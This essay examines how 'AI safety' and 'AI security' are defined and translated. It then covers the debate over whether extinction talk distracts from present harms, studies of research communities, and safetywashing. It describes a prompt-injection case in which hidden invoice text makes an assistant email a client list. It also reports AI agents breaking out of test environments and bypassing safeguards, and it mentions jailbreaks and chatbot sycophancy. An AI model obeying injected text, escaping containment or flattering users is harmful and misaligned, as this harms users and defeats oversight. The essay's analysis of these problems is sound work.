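People often switch from one meaning to another without saying so. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* starts with the first meaning, reporting that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lag behind American ones in security. Its summary then adds that these shortcomings, together with censorship, may pose risks to developers, consumers and US national security. Censorship, however, is not a vulnerability to attack. A model that is easy to hijack is a problem for whoever installs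 it, but it threatens the country only if, for example, power stations or government offices use it.

A British speech from October 2026 moves from the second meaning towards the third. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister began his account of the government's duties with a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. The ban protects people from others who use AI but does little to protect the state. He then turned to the safety of the British public and defence against "emerging threats". *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes him calling frontier AI "a question of national security".

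The third meaning can also be hard to separate from the others. The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026) reports that the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, would urge countries to cooperate before the technology "falls into wrong hands". That phrase could refer to a thief who steals a model, a fraudster who pays for a chatbot or a hostile government. Better protection against theft would help against the thief but not the fraudster, who already has access as a customer.

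### The boundary in "AI Safety vs. AI Security"

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended. Their example is a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and notices if the results differ. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and Eve could alter the same word in the same way, but the defences against them come from different fields.

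In one account, AI safety is a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. An attack may expose secrets, tamper with the system or put it out of service. Each security problem involves something of value, an adversary who wants to exploit it and a weakness that makes this possible.

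By these definitions, a biased hiring program and a superintelligence with the wrong goals are both safety problems, because nobody intended either harm. Other researchers have begun to use these definitions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, adopts the definition of safety word for word.

Misuse fits Lin and colleagues' definition of security less well, because that definition covers only attacks on the AI system. They place misuse where safety and security overlap, and for chatbots they list the deliberate production of disinformation and malicious code under security. A propagandist who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its filters has attacked the filters. But if the chatbot has no filters and writes what the propagandist asks for, nobody has attacked it, though the public receives the same lies. By counting this as a security problem, Lin and colleagues go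 beyond their own definition, from protecting AI systems to protecting people from those who use them.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) avoids this difficulty by treating safety as the overall aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes and security as protection against one source of them. The propagandist's lies are then a safety matter whether or not he had to compromise a system.

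Some precautions serve both purposes. Suppose a bank forbids its AI assistant to transfer more than £1,000 without staff approval. The rule guards against both mistakes by the assistant and con artists. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues more generally that whether such a rule counts as safety or security depends on the source of risk people have in mind, not on its wording.

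### The case for managing both

A year before Lin and colleagues, Qi and colleagues had argued that people who manage AI risk must explicitly include both safety and security, whatever definitions they prefer. They worried that a misunderstanding would leave one of them out. Academics might call for "AI safety" rules and assume that these cover attacks, while officials used to separating the two write rules only about accidents.

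Qi and colleagues give an example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cyberattacks, and a law followed in 2022. AI research had a similar gap. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded work on defending them against adversaries. In one technical report on a large language model, Qi and colleagues found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never in reference to the security of the AI itself.

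By 2026, research on attacks had overtaken research on accidental failures, at least for AI agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) sorts 61 papers on the safety of agents into 23 on accidental failures, 29 on attacks and nine on both. It warns against treating coverage of accidental failures as coverage of attacks, or the reverse.

The difference also explains an old disagreement about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Sceptics said that a jailbroken model's instructions for a bomb were too naive to be dangerous. Security researchers answered that the safeguard had failed, and that such a failure would matter more once models were more capable. They were right to look ahead, because models have improved enormously since then. But a safeguard that a determined attacker can defeat may still prevent many accidental harms, and Qi and colleagues warn against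 dismissing it.

An attack can also invalidate a safety argument. Zhao imagines a safety case for a self-driving car, in which the makers claim that the car has a precaution against every hazard they identified. An attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes how sensitive the car is to what it sees. The car is now dangerous, even if the makers analysed every hazard on their list correctly. A safety feature, such as a maintenance password meant for emergencies, can itself give attackers a way in.

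The advice that risk managers should consider both safety and security is sound, but it is less helpful when the two conflict. If a defence against criminals makes the hospital's software miss two more patients a year, the hospital has to judge how likely an attack is, which is what it is least able to estimate.

### Three hard cases

#### A document that tricks an assistant

An accountant asks an AI assistant to summarise an invoice. The sender has hidden an instruction in white text to email the firm's client list to an outside address, and the assistant follows it. CAISI calls this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. Lin and colleagues class it as a security failure because somebody planned it.

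Now suppose that the document is an ordinary letter that ends "please forward to all clients". The author meant this for a human colleague, but the assistant obeys and sends confidential figures to hundreds of people. In both cases the weakness is that the assistant follows instructions in text that it was only supposed to read, but this is a safety failure because there is no attacker. Intent is therefore more useful for classifying incidents than for classifying defects. An engineer who makes the assistant ask before it sends anything outside the firm reduces both risks, but has to test the fix on ordinary letters as well as the most malicious ones that a red team, whose members play the attackers, can write.

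#### Theft of a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers and try to remove its safeguards. Lin and colleagues count model theft as a security problem, and it fits their definition exactly. The model hasn't malfunctioned, and nobody outside the company has been harmed yet. The thief may later sell the model to fraudsters or give it to a rival state, so one theft can involve all three meanings of AI security.

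Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Fraudsters and rival states can then get the same abilities as they would by stealing the weights, but without a security breach. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) proposes that this can be a safety problem without being a security problem because people judge security against a policy that the system's owner writes, and safety against the risk that a society will tolerate. Publishing the weights doesn't violate the owner's policy as theft would, but in both cases the public's risk depends on what the model can do and who has it.

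#### A model that acts like an intruder

In November 2026 the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. If a human did these things, most people would call it a security breach. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, harm from an agent with misaligned goals is a safety problem, because neither its developer nor its user intended it. The people who run the invaded system would find much the same traces in their records whether or not anyone intended the harm.

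If a model deceives its developer or undermines its safeguards, Singhal would call that a breach regardless of what the model intended, because computer scientists commonly define a breach as a system entering a state that its policy forbids. He therefore argues that companies that keep models inside boundaries they drew themselves are providing security, and haven't shown that the risk to society is acceptable. He compares this to a gun locked in a safe, which is secure, while a society is safe from guns because of its laws, training and norms. He grants that such boundaries can reduce real risk, but objects to treating them as proof of safety. That objection would apply whether companies called them "safety" or "security".

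An engineer choosing a method may find it more useful to ask whether the source of the harm adapts to the defences, as Eve does and noise on Alice's line does not. A capable agent that is blocked while pursuing a task may look for another way in, even if it bears nobody any malice. It therefore belongs in the attacker's column of the hospital table, where removing 99 faults out of 100 may achieve nothing. Researchers can still call this problem "safety", but they need the worst-case methods of security to deal with it.

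### Languages that divide the ground differently

Many languages use one word for both safety and security. Chinese has *anquan* and Russian has *bezopasnost*. Spiekermann lists German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Portuguese *segurança* and Swedish *säkerhet*. *Security Culture* describes an English speaker wondering whether a German *Sicherheitskultur* is meant to protect people from danger or to stop them from breaking rules. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic comparison, finds that the English, German and Chinese concepts also differ from one another more than many people would expect.

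French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but they don't match the English pair. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* uses *sûreté* for protection against terrorism and other malicious acts, except in the phrase for nuclear safety. The glossary's English version translates *sûreté* as "safety" but defines it as what English speakers call security. *Sécurité* can mean either safety or security. It means security in the French title of ISO's *Security and resilience* (2021), a standard vocabulary.

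Zhao, of Wuhan University, thinks that using one Chinese word, *anquan*, for both safety and security does practical harm. If reviewers of the self-driving car write down an "*anquan* problem", they may check the list of hazards and never ask who could tamper with an update. He proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word already used for guarding people and buildings, for security. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and writers would add the new term beside them.

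The most serious objection he considers is that the existing usage is too well established to change. He replies that new papers and textbooks can adopt the new usage before the law does. To the objection that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term, he replies that "firewall" and "cloud" didn't at first either. Others may say that safety and security are too entangled to separate, and he answers that doctors distinguish a disease's causes from its symptoms although the two are connected.

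Zhao grants that Chinese researchers can explain the difference when they need to. Having two words makes the ideas easier to keep apart, but English speakers still mix them up. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the American networking company, says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently.

The problem is more serious in international agreements. Qi and colleagues recall that American officials could often share nuclear safety technology with other countries, but sharing information about nuclear security could reveal weaknesses in America's own defences. The officials had to specify which they meant, especially to countries with a single word for both. An agreement to exchange information on AI *anquan* would be similarly ambiguous. One government might expect accident reports, while another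 might expect the prompts that defeat its rival's safeguards.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translation can hide even a deliberate change from one to the other. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a translator who used *anquan* for both words would have kept the same Chinese name. Anyone translating the title of China's AI Safety Governance Framework into English has to choose between the two words, although the Chinese doesn't specify which is meant. Such ambiguity may help negotiators agree on a text, because each side can read its own priorities into it, but it postpones the disagreement until somebody has to implement the text. Negotiators could avoid much of this by specifying whether a treaty covers accidents, attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, or all of them.

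### Does national security lower the standard?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that attention to national security has made AI testing less strict. Attention to attackers should make it stricter, since it means testing for the worst case instead of the average one. Khlaaf and Myers West say that officials who believe America is in an arms race with China see delay as more dangerous than a faulty system, so they accept risks in military AI that they would reject in other equipment. They cite the US vice president, JD Vance, who said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They reply that power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering.

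They also deny that an arms race requires lower standards. Chauncey Starr, whose work on risk limits they use against AI companies, helped develop the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima and worked out his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union.

Their second complaint extends their objection to assessing safety in general. They say that the US defence department and the UK's AI Security Institute have favoured broad evaluations of what models can do over evidence that a system works for a particular military job, such as identifying targets. Commercial models may also add weaknesses to military networks, and the US Navy's chief information officer advised against using them in operations. Outsiders struggle to check any of this because companies keep their development methods secret and armed forces classify how they use the models.

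In a statement for AI Now on the renaming of the British institute, Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that it might investigate such dangers. But she feared that "under the banner of security" it would scrutinise frontier models superficially and clear them for defence use too early. She wanted people insulated from industry partnerships to conduct independent evaluations like those used for safety-critical systems.

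Defenders of the security agencies can reply that civilians can't run some tests. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester may need to know which steps are secret. A university researcher usually doesn't know, and couldn't publish the result if she did. Qi and colleagues' nuclear example supports part of this, because it shows that openness about security can create a danger. Narayan makes a related case for expertise inside the state, citing the more than one hundred technical specialists at the AI Security Institute. He compares the need today with the need in the 1830s, when British laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the government appointed inspectors to enforce them.

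This is a good argument about who should test for knowledge of weapons. It doesn't show that the same people should decide how much risk is acceptable, and it provides no evidence that a model is fit to choose targets. Keeping a test's contents secret also doesn't require keeping its standard secret. An agency could classify its questions about nuclear weapons and still publish the limit a model has to meet, who set the limit, and whether the model met it.

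## Whether the meanings compete with one another

A tester who spends the afternoon checking a model for nuclear secrets can't spend it checking for racial bias. This is a problem only if nobody else is checking for bias. Many people in AI ethics believe talk of extinction takes money and attention from the harms they study. Some people who fear extinction complain that a wide agenda takes money and attention from the gravest risks. Evidence can help settle these complaints, because both are claims about how people react to what others say about AI.

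### The dispute over the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months, citing "potentially catastrophic effects on society". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural*, recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's harm to society. These critics said the letter gave too much weight to speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. A pause in training would not have affected the chatbots and hiring programs already on sale.

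Others soon took up the complaint. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on judging risks in public debate, quotes the headline of a 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A committee of the British House of Lords also made the argument, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it didn't rule out catastrophe.

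The distraction argument has three premises:

1. The attention and money available for AI's risks are limited.
2. Talk of extinction draws them away from present harms.
3. AI companies gain from this shift.

Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", in which people whom AI harms today have to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative future risk. That result doesn't depend on the third premise, which offers a reason the shift might continue even if it did harm.

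### The complaint about dilution

The opposite argument also starts from limited resources. Suppose a company has ten safety researchers, all working on loss of control. If it asks them to address biased hiring and offensive jokes as well but hires nobody new, less work gets done on loss of control. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted separate names partly because he feared this kind of outcome.

A second part of the complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "scoping argument", is that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague for engineers to build into a model or its training. For example, an engineer who can act on "miss no more than 5% of urgent scans" may not know how to implement "respect the community's values".

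Both ethics and AI safety use vague terms. People in AI safety have talked for years about "aligning the system with human values", which is no more precise than the language of ethics. Ethics researchers have also produced many things an engineer can use. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) identifies 79 kinds of remedy in the ethics literature, including measures of fairness, audits of algorithms and ways to collect less personal data. Some of the 70 kinds it identifies in the safety literature, such as decision theory, are harder for an engineer to put into practice.

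The first part of the complaint is harder to dismiss, and it depends on the same premise as the distraction argument, that both groups draw on one fixed budget. If so, each group loses what the other gains, and both complaints can be true at once. Both are much weaker if the groups draw on separate budgets that can grow.

### Is there one budget?

Different donors have often funded the two kinds of work. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good and Also Protect the World* reports that Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. A joint project on AI ethics and governance at MIT and Harvard received $26 million between 2017 and 2022. If Musk had not made his gift, the money would not necessarily have gone to the MIT and Harvard project.

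*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), gives the best available estimate of safety funding. It puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024, which implies about $450–750 million for the latter. The organisation was appealing for more donors, so it had a reason to stress how small the field was.

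Estimates of funding for AI ethics are rougher. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post for grant seekers, mentions half a billion dollars from ten foundations for research on AI ethics, fairness and governance. New calls for proposals continue to appear, including one in September 2026 from Humanity AI (2026), an American funding programme, which offered $10 million for community projects on education, work and the arts.

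The ratio of these two totals would be misleading because the estimate for safety covers one year, the half-billion may cover several, and "governance" could be counted in either. The figures do show that donors kept giving to work on present harms after 2023, but that work might have received more if nobody had talked about extinction.

Coefficient Giving also explains why money doesn't move freely between causes. Conservative policy groups gain credibility from conservative donors, and groups working on European policy gain it from European donors. Many organisations also don't want a single funder to supply most of their budget, so each dollar from another donor can allow the main funder to give roughly one dollar more.

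Far larger sums may be coming. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds a stake worth about $130 billion. Anthropic has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, which many people would count as a present harm.

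With sums like these, the two groups have less reason to compete for money, but they would still compete to persuade the few people who decide how to spend it. A researcher who studies how Anthropic's products harm workers may also hesitate to ask a fund owned by Anthropic for a grant.

### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Attention is scarcer than money, since a newspaper has only one front page. The most direct test of the second premise is by two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in all:

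- Study 1 had 3,000 American participants.
- Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each study into four groups. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about AI's immediate risks and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

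Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they were asked whether AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. Because that question mixed two things, participants in Study 2 rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Participants in Study 3 answered all three questions.

If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The differences were:

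| Question about immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause them, or could it? | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant would the impact be? | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and because testing that many will produce some striking results by chance, they applied a stricter standard. By that standard, only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 is statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 just misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It did not recur in Study 3, which was larger.

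In Studies 1 and 3, people who had read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants in Study 3 still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The title's terms come from economics. People who drink more tea tend to drink less coffee, which is a substitute, and use more milk, which is a complement. The rise in Study 1 suggests that worries about AI may be complements too, but the effect was smaller and no longer significant in Study 3. Hoes herself was more careful than the post, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically"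 at the expense of present ones.

She is right to be cautious, partly because a participant can rate both bias and extinction ten out of ten, while a foundation that funds work on both has to split its budget. The experiments also tested five headlines, while the complaint is about years of news coverage. They took place in 2024, before an AI model had attacked a real software project during a test.

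Some campaigners have concluded that talk of extinction doesn't hold attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest both in getting the answer right and in recommending a campaign.

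If they are right, people who fear extinction have a reason to talk more about present harms. But this would help them only if it led to rules that also reduce the risk of extinction, and a law against unfair dismissal by algorithm would do little to reduce that risk.

### Funders, editors and legislators

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured the average member of the public and weren't designed to measure the few hundred people who award grants or schedule parliamentary debates. Those people also hear arguments in forms that an online survey can't imitate, such as a private briefing or an offer to pay for a reporter.

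*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports on one such offer, from a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement. Coverage of every kind of harm could grow if editors use the money to hire additional reporters, but if they reassign the reporter who covered workplace surveillance, the money will have drawn attention away from a present harm.

Evidence about governments mostly counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which a government that takes up extinction risk drops discrimination. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that AI ethics has been unusually successful at getting policymakers' attention, and that government documents on AI strategy very commonly include large sections on ethics. Wang notes that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued seven months after the pause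 letter, covered civil rights and job disruption as well as biosecurity.

But a government can include a topic in a document without spending much on it. Enforcing a rule takes inspectors, and a government that hires twenty biologists to test models may have no money left for people who understand discrimination law. A proper test of the distraction argument would compare staff, budgets and enforcement before and after officials became interested in extinction risk. The House of Lords committee's warning shows that legislators have heard the argument, but it is no evidence that anyone had distracted them.

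*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither warnings of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms fits the global South well. One of its examples is Kenya, which had suffered from online misinformation before large language models existed. People there could lose out whichever view prevails in London or Washington.

### Do companies gain?

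Talk of extinction could help an AI company in at least three ways. It advertises the product, because a system that might end civilisation sounds capable of ordinary business tasks. It draws lawmakers' attention to future models and away from those already on sale. And it can justify licences that small competitors can't afford. Bristow and colleagues say that companies can exploit stories about powerful, uncontrollable AI for financial gain whether or not the stories are true.

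A company can profit from a warning that is true, as makers of smoke alarms do from warnings about fire. The profit is a reason to look for independent evidence, and people who don't sell AI also warn about it.

Companies also don't all benefit from the same argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate problems. Meta was giving away its models' weights at the time, so strict rules for powerful models would have worked against its interests. A company can call extinction risk a distraction or emphasize it, depending on which rules it wants to resist.

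The third premise is therefore true of some companies in some disputes. It does little to support the second premise, because a company may try to shift public attention and fail.

### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller's study of conference papers measures the separation between the two groups more closely than any other work discussed here. Competition might lead the groups to avoid each other, but separation alone doesn't show that they compete. Cardiologists and dentists, for example, seldom write papers together, but they don't compete for patients.

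The researchers started with 102,329 papers and listed 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that matched a term but were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Each paper's score is the share of its matched terms that are safety terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. Only 609 papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between pure safety and pure ethics. The researchers scored authors in the same way, based on their papers.

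The 83.1% figure is the share of co-author links that join two people in the same camp. It measures homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. If the two camps were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, the share would be about 50%.

Roytburg and Miller compared the real co-authorship network with two kinds of randomised network. In the first, everyone keeps the same co-authors, but the labels "safety" and "ethics" are reassigned at random. In the second, each author keeps the same number of co-authors, but who works with whom is shuffled at random. The real network had significantly more links within camps than either kind of randomised network.

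These tests rule out pure chance, but they don't account for how joint papers affect the labels. Suppose Ana and Ben have two papers each, one of which they wrote together. If the joint paper is about reward hacking, it makes both of them look more like safety researchers. Co-authors will therefore tend to share a label even if they ignore camps when choosing partners. Both kinds of shuffling remove this built-in resemblance along with any real preference, so they can't separate the two. A better test would label Ana and Ben using only the papers they didn't write together.

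It is also unclear how Roytburg and Miller treated the 51% of authors in the network who had used terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 73.5% for the safety camp and 68.2% for the ethics camp. For every 100 links between the camps, these figures imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a camp. This calculation works only if every author belongs to exactly one camp. Whether Roytburg and Miller left out the authors who used both sets of terms or assigned them to a camp, the 83.1% can't show how much those authors connect the two camps.

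#### The people in between

The abstract also says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the detailed results are about authors. Of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, 88.1% pass through the best-connected 5% of authors.

When Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of the concentration that makes this sound fragile has nothing to do with safety or ethics. A few prolific people connect almost any research network.

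The distances between researchers are also less dramatic than the word "schism" suggests. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five links could connect:

| Pair of authors | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| One from each camp | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

If the labels were random, the figure for a pair with one researcher from each camp would be 21.5%, so there is some separation. But ethics researchers are slightly harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers, so the camps do not look like two closed groups.

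#### Sorting papers by keyword

Keywords are a crude way to sort research. Roytburg and Miller tested theirs on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-alarm rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore added the language model, whose decisions agreed closely with those of two human readers.

The study used the language model to choose which papers to keep, but it still used keywords to measure how far each one leaned towards safety or ethics. "Explainability" is on the safety list, although ethics researchers study explanations too, so a paper on explaining loan refusals might count as pure safety if it used no term from the ethics list. The study also covers only conference papers, which leaves out the blogs and company reports where much of the argument takes place.

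The results support the conclusion that safety and ethics researchers collaborate with one another less than they would by chance. They don't show how much less, or that either group has lost anything as a result.

### What the two literatures share

Researchers who never meet can still work on the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy, without seeing which conference or laboratory it came from.

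They found seven kinds of risk that both groups study:

- systems whose decisions nobody can explain
- systems whose makers misunderstood what was needed
- unreliable benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare models
- weak governance
- secrecy about training data
- conditions that differ from those in the training data
- malicious use

Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same research. Ethics researchers study explanations of AI systems so that someone can be held to account when a system fails, while safety researchers hope to use them to prevent failures. For example, a woman refused a bank loan needs a reason she can dispute. The diagram of a model's parts that an engineer needs to look for signs of deception would be of no use to her.

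Ethics and safety researchers still differ greatly in some of their methods. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, a method not studied in the ethics papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined whether the two literatures are becoming more alike. They used a program to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. When they compared every safety paper with every ethics paper from the same year, they found that the average similarity has risen over time, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers.

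This may reflect real convergence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools could be making all scientific prose sound the same. Another possible explanation is that both groups began studying language models after ChatGPT appeared, so their papers now share a vocabulary even when they address different questions. The safety collection also combines an earlier review that stopped in 2023 with a later search of laboratories' websites, so the recent papers may come from a different mix of researchers. Repeating the comparison with papers from a fixed set of authors would help to rule out this last explanation.

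### Four ways to deal with the disagreement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which people respond to these tensions:

- In *radical confrontation*, they try to discredit the other side, for instance by accusing the founders of AI safety of bad motives or by dismissing ethics as "non-technical".
- In *disengagement*, they refuse to discuss the matter and say that everyone should get on with the technical work.
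- In *compartmentalised coexistence*, they share a conference or a committee but leave each other alone. One group handles fairness and the other alignment.
- In *critical bridging*, they state openly where they disagree and look for problems they can work on together.

The dispute over the pause letter was partly a confrontation, although criticising a proposal isn't the same as trying to discredit the people who made it. As an example of coexistence, Roytburg and Miller note that even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to unite the fields, tends to put them in separate tracks in its calls for papers.

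Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour critical bridging, and they would start with shared problems and leave the harder task of reconciling communities or philosophies for later. Their own categories suggest one such problem. They list sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, under safety, and emotional over-reliance on AI under ethics. A chatbot that flatters a lonely man until he stops seeing his friends belongs on both lists. If each group studies only its half of the problem, safety researchers may make the chatbot less flattering without checking whether the man depends on it any less.

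Bristow and colleagues recommend something close to coexistence, saying that an organisation can settle differences over priorities by giving separate teams responsibility for separate concerns. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want to merge the fields, oppose this, but they criticise coexistence too harshly. Separate teams make sense where the work needs different skills, as with biased lending and dangerous viruses, although both teams would need to work together on the lonely man's chatbot.

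Bristow and colleagues also advise people to test contentious claims with evidence where they can, and to say publicly when they agree with the other side. An ethics researcher who supports testing AI models for dangerous weapons knowledge may persuade people who would ignore the same advice from someone at MIRI.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that some goals may be incompatible and that confrontation can then be more useful than compromise. Workers who want to ban a surveillance system, for example, gain little from a joint project to make it more accurate.

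### A term that people can share without agreeing

Victor Zhenyi Wang argues that such different groups keep using the same words because AI safety is a "boundary object", something that lets communities work together from a loose common understanding without agreeing on a precise definition. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer introduced the idea in a 1989 study of a natural history museum in California. Trappers, amateur collectors and professional biologists all helped build the museum's collection. A dead animal meant something different to each group, but they only needed to agree on how to preserve and label it.

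Biden's executive order is Wang's example of such cooperation. Civil rights lawyers and specialists in biological weapons could both support an order on "safe" AI because each group found its own concern in it. Neither group had to persuade the other that its concern was more important.

The term's looseness causes trouble when an official has to decide whether a model is "safe", because the answer depends on which meaning they use. Wang compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy the bill and still discriminate, or follow the Blueprint and still cause a catastrophe.

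The word "safety" can also hide a tradeoff. Wang says American restrictions on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but become a "safety" measure when people describe them as a way to limit dangerous AI. The restrictions might slow the spread of powerful systems, but they might also make a catastrophe more likely by increasing tension between two nuclear powers. People who hear only the word "safety" may not think to ask which effect is larger.

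The Pro-Human AI Coalition shows both the benefit and the risk. It brings together more than 50 organisations, and its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Its members want AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and they plan to design systems that are "safe, open, and fair". They can agree on many of the things those words cover, such as resisting AI companies' lobbyists. But if "open" means publishing a powerful model's weights, people who fear that terrorists will use the model may call publication unsafe, while others see openness as a defence against corporate power. Humanity AI gives priority to open models when it funds work that depends on a model.

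A loose term is most useful when the groups want the same action for different reasons. A law that makes companies report serious incidents can help both people who study discrimination and people who study loss of control, even if they disagree about which incidents matter most. When the groups want incompatible actions, as with open weights, the shared term only delays the argument, which may then come up in a technical committee where fewer people can take part.

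### Safetywashing

Disagreement about what "safety" means also makes it easier to pass off a general improvement as progress on safety. This is called safetywashing, after "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. Roytburg and Miller cite *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues that examined whether safety benchmarks measure safety. It found that scores on many of them correlate closely with a model's general ability.

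Suppose a company releases three models in turn. The numbers are invented:

| Model | General ability | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Second | 70 | 71 | 58 |
| Third | 90 | 89 | 61 |

The company can truthfully advertise a rise from 52 to 89 on test A. But scores on test A track general ability so closely that the company might have achieved this without any safety researchers. A rise on test B would probably mean that somebody had worked on the problem, because test B measures a behavior that doesn't improve by default as models become more capable, such as refusing to flatter the user.

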